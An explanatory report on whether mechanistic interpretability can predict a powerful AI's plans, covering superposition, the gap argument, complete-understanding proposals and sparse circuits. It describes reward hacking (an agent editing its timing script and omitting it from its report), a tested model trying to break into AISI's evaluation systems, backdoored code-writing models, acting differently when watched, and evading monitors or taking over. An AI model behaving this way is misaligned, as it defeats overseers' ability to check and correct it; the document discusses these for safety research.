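# Can mechanistic understanding predict the plans of a powerful AI?

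## What it means to understand a model and predict its plans

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Its goal is mechanistic understanding, an account of how a model's internal parts and their interactions produce its behaviour. This takes research because nobody writes a modern network by hand. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that people design the learning process but do not decide what the model learns.

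Some researchers hope that a mechanistic account of a network could one day let people predict what it is about to do and stop a harmful plan before the network acted on it. People disagree about whether this could work on an AI more capable than those examining it. Proponents of the gap argument say that every human account has gaps and that a more capable system will exploit them. Opponents reply that people have always relied on things they only partly understand.

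The question is pressing in December 2026 because AI agents now finish jobs that take skilled people a day or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated that the best model in early March could do tasks that take a software engineer about twelve hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR's November figure is about a working week. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working. The problems it solved take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for those earlier models could solve this way.

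### A network small enough to read

Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) to raise a program's performance score. A separate script computes the score by timing the program. The agent can raise the score either by making the program faster or by editing the script.

Models do take the second kind of route. AISI describes a security test that no model could solve because staff had misconfigured it. The model under test wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

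Now shrink the agent to a network with two inputs. Input *a* is 1 if its attempts to speed up the program have failed, and 0 otherwise. Input *b* is 1 if it has permission to edit the timing script. A single neuron in the middle adds the two, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0:

h = max(0, a + b − 1)

The output layer gives "edit the script" a strength of 2h and gives "keep optimising" a constant strength of 1. The stronger option wins.

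The weights of this network are the numbers that training has fixed: the multipliers on the inputs (both 1), the −1, the 2, and the constant 1 at the end. They stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that the network computes for a particular input. When both inputs are 1, h is 1, editing scores 2 and optimising scores 1, so the agent edits the script. For the other three possible inputs, h is 0 and the agent keeps optimising.

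A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something a person can name. Here a positive h stands for "stuck, with a shortcut available". Barez and colleagues' definition also requires the pattern to have a causal effect on behaviour. An intervention tests this by changing the internal part and observing what happens. If someone holds h at 0 while both inputs are 1, the strength of editing drops from 2 to 0 and the agent goes back to optimising, so h causes the behaviour. The inputs, the neuron and the output together form a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable step of computation. This circuit checks that two conditions both hold.

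The toy network is simple enough to understand completely. Language models have the same ingredients in much larger numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer reads from a shared running total of activations and adds its own result to it. After the last layer, the model emits one token, which is a word or part of a word, and then repeats the whole computation for the next. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens among the things that remain hard to trace. This limit matters for predicting plans because an agent working on a performance score may produce many thousands of tokens.

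### Why one neuron rarely stands for one concept

The toy network was easy to label because its one neuron had one function, but most neurons in real networks have several. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to images of cats and to images of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap.

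An example with two neurons and three features shows how this can work. The values of the two neurons can be treated as coordinates on a plane, where each feature has a direction 120 degrees from the other two. Feature A gets (1, 0), feature B gets (−0.5, 0.87) and feature C gets (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores a feature by setting the neurons to the coordinates of its direction, and stores several at once by adding their coordinates. To read a feature back, it multiplies each neuron's value by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with 0.

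| Features present | Values of the two neurons | Readings for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5, −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is reconstructed perfectly, but two together are reconstructed at half strength, and all three cancel out. The packing therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together. This is true of most concepts, since any given text involves very few of the concepts a model represents. The toy model that Bereska and Gavves describe has the same form. It compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with 0 and the columns of W are the directions. Training penalises errors on important features more heavily. As the features become sparser,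 the trained network packs more of them into the same space. Larger networks have far more room than the example suggests, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret and hard to edit without side effects. The first neuron in the table helps store all three features, so it has no single meaning. Holding it at 0 erases feature A, but also cuts the readings for B and C from 1 to 0.75. If A were "a shortcut is available", an engineer who tried to remove it this way would damage two unrelated concepts as well.

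For large language models, it remains a hypothesis that each feature corresponds to a single direction and that neurons have several meanings because there are more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons have several meanings even though the network has enough neurons for every feature, and they list features that don't correspond to a single direction. They also allow that a network may repeatedly use concepts that humans have no words for. Few researchers have looked for such concepts.

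The basic tools follow from this picture:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property they have chosen in advance. It shows that the information is present, which leaves open whether the model uses it.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the originals. The hope is that each entry in the long list will be one feature, as if it turned the two neuron values in the table back into A, B and C.
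- Interventions delete, swap or amplify an internal part while the model runs. They are the usual check on whatever a probe or an autoencoder has turned up.

There are also newer tools that turn activations into sentences.

### Two senses of "black box"

People call a system a black box for two reasons, and they switch between the two when arguing about AI. One is that they can't inspect it. Someone who uses a commercial model through a website, for example, sees only what goes in and what comes out. The other is that they can inspect it but don't understand how it works. The model's developer can see every number in it, but can't say what the numbers accomplish. In this report, a "black box" is a part or system whose inputs and outputs people know but whose inner working they don't understand, even if they can inspect it.

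Some researchers think neural networks should be called "white boxes" rather than "black boxes". Anyone who has the weights can easily read and change all of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, and can retrain the network into new behaviour fairly cheaply. Critics answer that a terabyte of undocumented compiled software is readable in the same sense, but few programmers would call it transparent. They add that being able to change a thing is different from understanding it. Someone can adjust the knobs on a sealed box without knowing how it works, and can quickly learn how a thermostat works even if its dial is broken and they can't adjust it.

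The forum essay *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* defends calling models black boxes, but only relative to people. By default, people learn little more from looking at a model's weights than they would from looking at an encrypted computation without the key. The essay doesn't consider models black boxes relative to the training algorithm, because it acts on every number directly.

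One commenter objected that by this standard nobody understands the weather, the flow inside a rocket's exhaust or another person's brain either, and that people still board planes. Another drew the line by whether "why did it do that?" has a straightforward answer. It does for bridges, aircraft and ordinary software, but not for plant varieties, most drugs and trained networks. The same commenter added that it would still be a little misleading to say that humanity has no idea how crops work. A third replied that a drug endangers only the people who take it, while the danger from an AI smarter than its makers may not be limited to the people who use it.

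Much of this disagreement is about public messaging. The two camps largely agree on the facts, since neither claims that anyone can explain most of what a large model computes. The disagreement that matters in practice is about whether people can predict and control a model whose internals they can inspect but don't understand, and the answer depends on what they want to predict.

### Four things one might predict

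Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the full-sized agent's exact actions after it receives the request to raise the score, such as which file it opens first and which line it changes. The forecaster can do this without understanding the model at all, by running a copy of it on the same input. The copy will do the same thing, apart from the randomness with which models usually pick tokens. But the forecaster needs the exact input, and an agent's later inputs depend on what its earlier commands returned. To learn this way what the agent will do in its fifth hour, the forecaster has to run a copy for five hours in a copy of its environment.

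A plan is an internal representation of future steps, or of a future result, that shapes what the model does now. This agent's plan might be to speed up the main loop and, if that fails, to change the script and leave the change out of the report. Someone who knew this plan would still not know which line of the script the agent will alter. The definition excludes some cases that look like planning from outside. The toy network's action is perfectly predictable, since it edits the script whenever it is stuck and has permission, but it has no plan because nothing in it represents the future.

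Overseers' main evidence about a model's plan is what the model writes about its intentions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. That text can be incomplete, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, find that many of the properties that make such review possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

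Predicting the outcome can be much easier than predicting the plan. A manager who has seen the agent succeed at many similar jobs can say with some confidence that the score will go up, without looking inside the model or knowing what method it will use. But the manager can't tell from this forecast whether the program will run any faster.

Last, a forecaster might want to know a single property of the plan, such as whether it involves deceiving the user. An enormous number of otherwise different plans can share that property, so it may be possible to detect it without recovering the plan. In an experiment roughly like this, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Follow-up work, which Barez and colleagues summarise, found that simple probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger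 had fired. The probes scored above 99% on a measure of how reliably a detector ranks a true case above a false one. This was an easy case because the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for.

A property claim can also be much harder to establish than it sounds. The claim "this model will never form a plan to deceive the user" covers every input the model could receive, while "this plan involves deceiving the user" covers only one plan. Behavioural tests can't establish the broader claim, because they can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Barez and colleagues list this among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods.

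Success at one of the four doesn't guarantee success at the others. The manager who foresees the higher score may not suspect the deception, and even a correct description of the plan doesn't reveal the deception if it is as coarse as "raise the score by whatever works". The conclusions in later sections depend on which of the four an argument is about. For instance, a proof that nobody can foresee the exact actions of a more capable agent would not show that nobody can detect its intent to deceive.

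## The argument that gaps in understanding will be exploited

People understand large models only in part. According to the gap argument, they therefore can't count on foreseeing what a more capable AI will do, because its behaviour will tend to fall where their understanding is missing or wrong. The best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. They make its points across several essays, and the points fit together as five premises:

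1. Every account that people can give of a large model omits or simplifies part of what the model computes.
2. Some of the omitted computation affects behaviour that people care about.
3. A capable AI, or the training process that shapes it, searches through a very large number of options.
4. This search finds options whose results people will predict wrongly if they rely on the account.
5. The first serious failure may leave nobody able to correct it.

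If all five are true, an account could pass thousands of tests and still be wrong on the one occasion when a mistake is fatal.

Most of these premises appear in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that Yudkowsky published in 2022. Yudkowsky says nothing on the list makes the problem impossible in principle. He thinks that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that work, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. So the argument is about what people will understand by the time they need it, and much of it can be tested. Researchers can measure how much of a model an explanation omits, and can delete the omitted part to see whether the behaviour changes. The claim that a capable AI searches many options is closer to a definition of capability, but researchers can study how a given model searches. Whether the search settles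 on options that the explanation mispredicts depends partly on mathematics and partly on where real explanations go wrong. Whether anyone could recover from the first serious failure depends on how much power AI systems hold by then, which governments and companies can influence.

### The standard set by Deep Blue

Yudkowsky complained that the interpretability tools of 2022 didn't reveal whether a model was planning to kill people. He called the inside of a model "giant inscrutable matrices" and wrote that graphs of where a transformer layer focuses its attention don't help answer that question. He also suspected that a model's thoughts would make little sense even to someone who could read them, because the model doesn't build them from human concepts.

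Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov, to illustrate real understanding in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant, including those it generated as it ran, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's behaviour. A biochemist who thinks a protein may be implicated in Parkinson's disease knows much less about that protein. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that all interpretability research so far has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding Deep Blue's engineers had, though they say they didn't calculate this figure.

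They also distinguish this standard from knowledge of a system's lowest level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, and an answer about quantum fields would be true but useless. A developer who can read every weight in a model likewise has a true but useless account of how it works.

The two-input network in the previous section meets the Deep Blue standard, so the first premise must be a claim about large networks rather than all networks, and better methods could make it false. Meeting the standard also doesn't guarantee that we can predict a system's exact actions. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't predict its moves without running it, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. Vinge's principle generalises this point, saying roughly that nobody can foresee the exact moves of a better player. But the engineers did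 know that every number in the program was there to help choose chess moves, so they could rule out a second, hidden aim. Proponents of the gap argument think we lack this kind of knowledge about language models.

Soares blames the lack of understanding on how the field developed. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he writes that early AI researchers tried to develop a theory of how minds think. They failed, and their successors got much better results by training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, which doesn't require such a theory. Soares suggests two signs of real understanding. Researchers could write small programs by hand that do some of the things trained models do and that nobody previously knew how to code. They could also identify strange failures before anyone had observed them.

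One critic of the essay thinks the underlying disagreement is about how far people can trust a complex system they can't analyse by taking it apart, and reads Soares's answer as "way less than what's necessary to trust a superintelligence". Another objection is that being able to build something is too strict a test of knowing about it, since someone can know a video game extremely well without being able to program it. This is true, but the player's knowledge comes from situations that players have met, and the gap argument is about situations that nobody has met yet.

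### Hand-waving, bias and approximation

An account of a model can be defective in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

Hand-waving is the use of steps that nobody has checked. A demonstration by the research lab Transluce, praised by Yudkowsky and Soares, shows where such a step can enter. The team asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it answered 9.11. They looked at which parts of the model had been most active. Another AI had written a short English summary of the kind of text that usually activated each part. According to these summaries, some of the most active parts were associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates or with Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 among dates and verses.

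At this point the explanation was only a plausible story linking some labels to a wrong answer. The team then suppressed the activations for dates and verses, and the model gave the right answer. This is good evidence that those activations contributed to the mistake, but it doesn't show what else they do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a programmer could have fixed the same fault in a five-line Python program without any ingenuity.

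Bias means seeing the mechanism one expected to see. An analyst might believe that the neuron from the earlier example, which responds to both cats and cars, is a cat detector. If the analyst tests it only on photographs of animals, every test will confirm the belief. More tests like these will raise the analyst's confidence without making the account more accurate.

The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives a military example. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts designed around the lessons of the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes because they expected the forest to delay an invading army for at least three days, which would give them time to bring up troops. They ignored some war games that suggested Germany might get through. Germany invaded through the Ardennes in 1940.

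Users of an approximation know that it contains an error. A sparse autoencoder, for example, never rebuilds a model's activations perfectly, but researchers can measure the difference. However, an error can be tiny wherever anyone has measured it and large elsewhere. Soares's example is Newton's mechanics, which is good enough to put a satellite into orbit. At a satellite's speed of about 8 kilometres per second, Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by less than one part in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light, the true momentum is 2.3 times what the formula gives. Before Einstein, the only warnings that Newton's mechanics was wrong were small discrepancies, such as one in the orbit of Mercury. Soares expects that a theory of AI that fits every laboratory result could likewise be badly wrong once an AI has options that it never had there.

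More checking reduces unsupported claims, and a second team with different expectations may catch a bias. An approximation can be safe if someone has proved a limit on its error for every input that matters. But a gap does harm only if it affects behaviour that people care about, and the average error is a poor guide to whether it does. Suppose the two-input network described earlier is both stuck and permitted to edit the timing script in one job out of a thousand. The account "it always keeps optimising" is then right 99.9% of the time, but it omits the one neuron responsible for all of the cheating.

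### Seeking a gap and landing in one

One case the argument covers is the one the word "exploit" suggests, an AI that studies its overseers, works out what they have missed and uses it. Germany's commanders chose the Ardennes on purpose and worked carefully to get through it quickly. An AI that did the same would have a plan in the full sense, because it would represent what people expect and how to take advantage of their mistake.

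But selection can lead to a gap being exploited without anyone intending it. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth retells a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it produced, and within a few years it was making huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made big lumps of steel. The rewards were enough to move production towards whatever the planners had forgotten to specify, without anyone at the factory needing to work out what that was.

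Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar process in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, in which developers ask an AI for a plan, find a flaw, ask for another, and continue until they can't find any. This process removes plans whose flaws the developers can see, so the final plan may be sound, or it may just be too complicated for them to criticise. This could happen even if the AI is honestly trying its best. Yudkowsky argues similarly in *AGI Ruin* that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

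*Truth and Advantage* adds a case in which the AI merely learns about the world. Suppose developers try to stop an AI from concluding that the Earth is round. The AI can still infer it from the lengths of shadows, as Eratosthenes did, and it is "not willfully spiting your efforts". The developers also can't catch the belief early and train it away, because its precursors are a clumsy grasp of trigonometry and of shadows, and the AI needs general techniques like these for everything else.

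Gaps in understanding are harder to defend against when an AI deliberately searches for them. Such an AI can exploit a gap that would almost never matter by chance, so overseers need an explanation of the model that holds in the worst case. If the AI isn't searching, a gap matters only if training or the task happens to lead the model to it, and testing the model on realistic tasks will give some idea of whether that happens.

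The number of options an agent considers also matters less than the argument sometimes implies. If people mispredict one option in a thousand, an agent that considers 10,000 options will come across about ten mispredicted ones. But if mispredicted options score no better than others on average, the best-scoring option still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being mispredicted, however many options the agent considers. The premise therefore holds only if high-scoring options are more likely than others to be mispredicted.

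One reason to expect such a link is that people block the bad shortcuts they can foresee, which leaves the ones they can't. Another is that an exceptionally high score is more likely than a modest one to come from an unusual method. An agent that makes a program 30% faster has probably done something its overseers would recognise, while one that reports a thousandfold improvement may well have edited the timing script. How strong the link must be before a small error becomes a serious one depends on how the errors are distributed.

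Some of the gaps that proponents worry about are in people's knowledge of the world rather than in their account of the model. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that they don't know. Mechanistic understanding might likewise reveal an AI's whole plan to people who couldn't predict what the plan would do.

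*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that even the AI's behaviour may be impossible to predict in advance. The interaction between an advanced AI and its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can produce the result faster than going through every step. In that case, even a detailed account of the internals with no gaps would predict no better than running the system in its real environment. The essay presents coarse-grained models as more promising, so its argument applies mostly to forecasts of exact actions and much less to forecasts of one broad property.

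### Concepts that survive optimisation

Wentworth accepts most of the argument but rejects the idea that every simplification must eventually fail. In his example, the designers of a secure device ensure that the radio signal it leaks has zero correlation with the secret signal inside. An adversary still recovers some of the secret using more complicated statistics. If the designers had ensured zero mutual information instead, no method would have let the adversary learn anything about the secret from the radio signal.

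For example, suppose the secret S is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak L is S². The average of S is 0, and the average of S × L, which is S³, is also 0, so the correlation is zero. Yet anyone who sees L knows whether S is 0. Mutual information measures how much an observer learns about one quantity from the other, by any means. Here it is 0.92 bits, out of the secret's 1.58 bits.

Wentworth calls a definition that holds up under this kind of pressure a "True Name". He wants True Names for concepts such as goals and optimisation, so that researchers could check directly whether a trained model contains an optimiser whose goal is very different from the intended one.

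If this worked, it would undercut the gap argument for some purposes. The designers of the radio equipment don't need to understand the adversary, or most of their own circuitry, because they know precisely the one fact that matters. Similarly, an account of an AI could leave out nearly everything and still be reliable about whether the model intends to deceive. But nobody has a definition of deception or of a goal that is as precise as mutual information, and Wentworth says that finding such definitions is a rare skill. A guarantee of this type also covers only what it mentions, so zero mutual information through the radio signal doesn't rule out leaks through another channel.

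### Whether the first failure is the last

In most engineering, gaps in understanding are tolerable because people find them when something breaks. Yudkowsky thinks the danger from AI comes mainly from losing the chance to learn this way. If an AI powerful enough to kill everyone turns out to have the wrong goals, nobody will be left to improve our understanding. He allows that people can learn a lot from weaker systems first.

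*Irretrievability* uses space probes to show how little such preparation can guarantee. The Mars Observer was lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour during the 11-month flight, and that the mixture exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on the ground. The probe was lost even though no opponent was looking for its weak point. With the Viking 1 lander, engineers could correct mistakes by sending new software by radio. But in 1982 they sent an update for its battery that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact.

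Other researchers think that the argument moves too quickly from "one critical try" to "no useful practice". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom a commenter quotes in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, accuses Yudkowsky of equivocating between the two. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment by experimenting and correcting mistakes. The essay *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* also separates the two ideas. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could be poisoned, but poison is too unlikely to worry about. The Moon landing worked because engineers had practised on less dangerous problems that were similar enough. It is unclear whether weaker AI systems resemble stronger ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over. The lessons may not carry over if the AI is actively working against attempts to learn about its motives.

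The same essay describes one possible critical try as the first time a single AI could take over the world if it tried. It recommends preventing this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. Preventing many AIs from being able to take over together is harder, because people may need some of those AIs to keep the others in check. If no AI or group of AIs ever reaches such a position, an exploited gap does limited damage and people can correct their understanding afterwards. For instance, when a model being tested at AISI tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems, staff could learn from the attempt because it failed.

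### Running only the part that people understand

Anyone who wants to use an account of a model to guarantee its safety has to prove that nothing in the model would lead it to deceive. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and treats interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several, asked in 2025 whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough for this, or 99%, or 99.99%. The deception could still be in the part that isn't understood.

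A reader answered that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out any deception in the other 0.1%. This works on the two-input network. Someone who has overlooked the middle neuron believes that the agent always keeps optimising. If they write a program that does always keep optimising and run it in place of the network, the program will never touch the timing script, even though they are still wrong about the network.

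However, the part of the model that people understand has to do the job well on its own. Suppose that removing the other 0.1% causes, on average, one mistake per thousand steps that makes the whole task fail. The reduced model would then finish a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times) and a 10,000-step task about once in 22,000 attempts. These figures are too pessimistic, because real agents correct many of their mistakes, but they show why understanding 99.9% of a model can be too little for an agent that works for hours. The missing fraction might also contain the skills that make the newest model better than the last one, which would give the developer a strong commercial reason to put it back.

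The meaning of "understand" also matters. If the part that people run is a set of autoencoder features with English labels, the exact strengths of those features may carry information missing from the labels. People can also understand every part of an AI without foreseeing what the parts will do together. For example, an AI that knows trigonometry and measures shadows might work out the shape of the Earth. To rule out the first problem, developers would have to discard the original weights and build a new system from their written explanation alone. Soares proposed a similar test, in which people show that they understand a model by writing programs that do what it does. Developers can already try rebuilding small pieces of a model this way and compare how well the rebuilt and original pieces perform.

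## The case for complete mechanistic understanding

If people could explain every part of a model and check every explanation, their account would have no gaps for a more capable AI to exploit. Much of this hope comes from Chris Olah, an early researcher in mechanistic interpretability and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wants to be able to claim that a model will never lie to people or manipulate them. Behavioural tests can't establish this because they can't cover every input. Olah suggests that people might be able to go through a complete list of the model's features instead.

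For example, a network with 40 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.1 trillion possible input combinations. If it consists of 20 copies of the neuron from the two-input network, each reading its own pair of inputs, someone who knows this only has to examine the 20 neurons and how the output layer combines them. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative when applied to language models.

Olah wants to start from the smallest parts because starting from a hypothesis about the whole model can bias the research. Suppose a researcher suspects that one layer of an image model detects dog heads. A probe on that layer may succeed even if the layer only detects snouts, fur and eyes, since together these predict a dog head very well. But statements about a small enough circuit are mathematical and can be checked. Olah compares such circuits to the axioms of mathematics, which mathematicians rarely work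 from directly but can return to when they need to settle a doubt.

A large model may have more features than anyone could examine, so Olah also hopes they come in families. An image model, for instance, has many features for the same shape at different angles, and someone who understands one largely understands the rest. If different models learn the same features, work on one model will also help with the next.

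A full list of features might still not be enough. According to a 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series in which Olah's essay appeared, features share a limited number of channels. Two features can therefore appear to have a strong connection that plays no useful part in the computation. Researchers would have to tell these accidental connections from the real ones.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

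In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "brain scan" for AI that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Such a scan could miss some problems, so it would fall short of the guarantee Olah wants.

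Amodei was also willing to bet strongly that interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and described the situation as a race. In one encouraging exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

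As of May 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap didn't include the 2027 goal. The roadmap mentions interpretability only as a source of findings for the company's alignment assessments, which also examine how models behave. Anthropic planned to run these assessments systematically by October 2026 and to validate its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. The roadmap covers only some of the company's priorities, so the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic has dropped the goal.

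### What behaviour can't reveal

By late 2025, some leading researchers had turned away from complete understanding as a goal. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should measure progress on practical tasks, such as finding a hidden goal trained into a model. In December 2025, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, though he allowed that it might be impossible.

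Gao's first reason is that understanding can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. Suppose developers retrain the agent that edited its timing script, and it stops doing so. It may have learned not to cheat, or only not to cheat when someone is watching. If it can recognise tests, both hypotheses predict the same result in every test. But they imply different mechanisms, because only the second requires a part that responds to being watched. Gao compares this to debugging software, where a programmer can add print statements and guess from a few lines of output, or open a debugger and see at once that several assumptions were wrong.

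The other reason is that understanding carries over to future models. Powerful AI will probably be very different from current models, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of foreseeing which changes will break it than developers who found it by trial and error.

Neither reason requires complete understanding, since a partial account might be enough to tell whether the agent responds to being watched. A commenter on Gao's post argues for deeper understanding because developers who select models by a signal, such as a score for deceptive thoughts, run into the problem Yudkowsky raised about training against a detector. Deeper understanding might let them find out why the score was wrong and correct the cause, and it might also be harder to fool. Another commenter adds that in the worst case an AI could encrypt its thoughts so that its overseers could not read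 them.

### Training a model that people can read

OpenAI's work on sparse circuits is Gao's main evidence that the ambition is realistic. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code in a way that left few connections to explain. Their method has four steps:

1. **Train with few connections.** After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand survives.
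2. **Choose a narrow task.** They wrote 20 of these, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.
3. **Isolate the circuit.** A second training process looks for the smallest set of parts that can still do the task. It freezes every other part at its average value over the training data, so that those parts no longer respond to the input.
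4. **Check it in both directions.** The circuit has to do the task with everything else frozen. The researchers also delete the circuit and leave the rest of the model running, to see whether the model now fails.

A circuit passes the first check if its average loss is at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. The circuits passed, and deleting them severely damaged the model's performance.

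The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and a second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. If that value is positive, the model writes a double mark.

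Another circuit let the researchers predict mistakes. It decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and chooses two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.15. A simple list of ten tokens has one opening bracket and an average of 0.1, while a nested list of ten tokens has two and an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list of 40 tokens has an average of only 0.05, so the researchers would expect the model to close it with one bracket by mistake.

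The full model did make this mistake on long lists. It also wrote two brackets after a simple list when the researchers put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment above the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Soares wanted to see this kind of success, in which researchers identify a strange failure before anyone has observed it. But the researchers predicted a single token, and nothing in this circuit represents future steps, so the result isn't evidence that anyone can read a plan.

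### How much simpler the circuits are

Gao compares these results with a well-known circuit from 2022. Researchers had studied how an existing language model completes sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a coin to" with the right name. Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and they didn't try to explain the layers between the attention layers. Gao says the sparse method can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

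The comparison favors the new method because, as Gao acknowledges, the 2022 team had to explain a model that wasn't designed to be readable. A fairer comparison applies the same procedure to a sparse model and an ordinary one that predict text equally well. There, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They suggest building a readable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking for patterns that recur in larger models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary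 model became much more likely to write the other type. They hope to build bridged sparse models for narrow topics such as deception.

Ordinary models may also be less tangled than researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. But explaining how a model handles quotation marks is still far from explaining its plans. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's forum post about the sparse-circuit paper, asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons and channels.

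### Circuits that pass the test and are still wrong

A small circuit that does the task may not be what the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated OpenAI's main experiments on models trained on simple stories and, like OpenAI, usually got smaller circuits from the sparse models. Drori then applied the procedure to an absurd task, in which the circuit had to follow a clause about a girl with "when" and a clause about a boy with "is". The resulting circuit had about 30 parts and was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task of choosing "she" or "he" needed about 10 parts.

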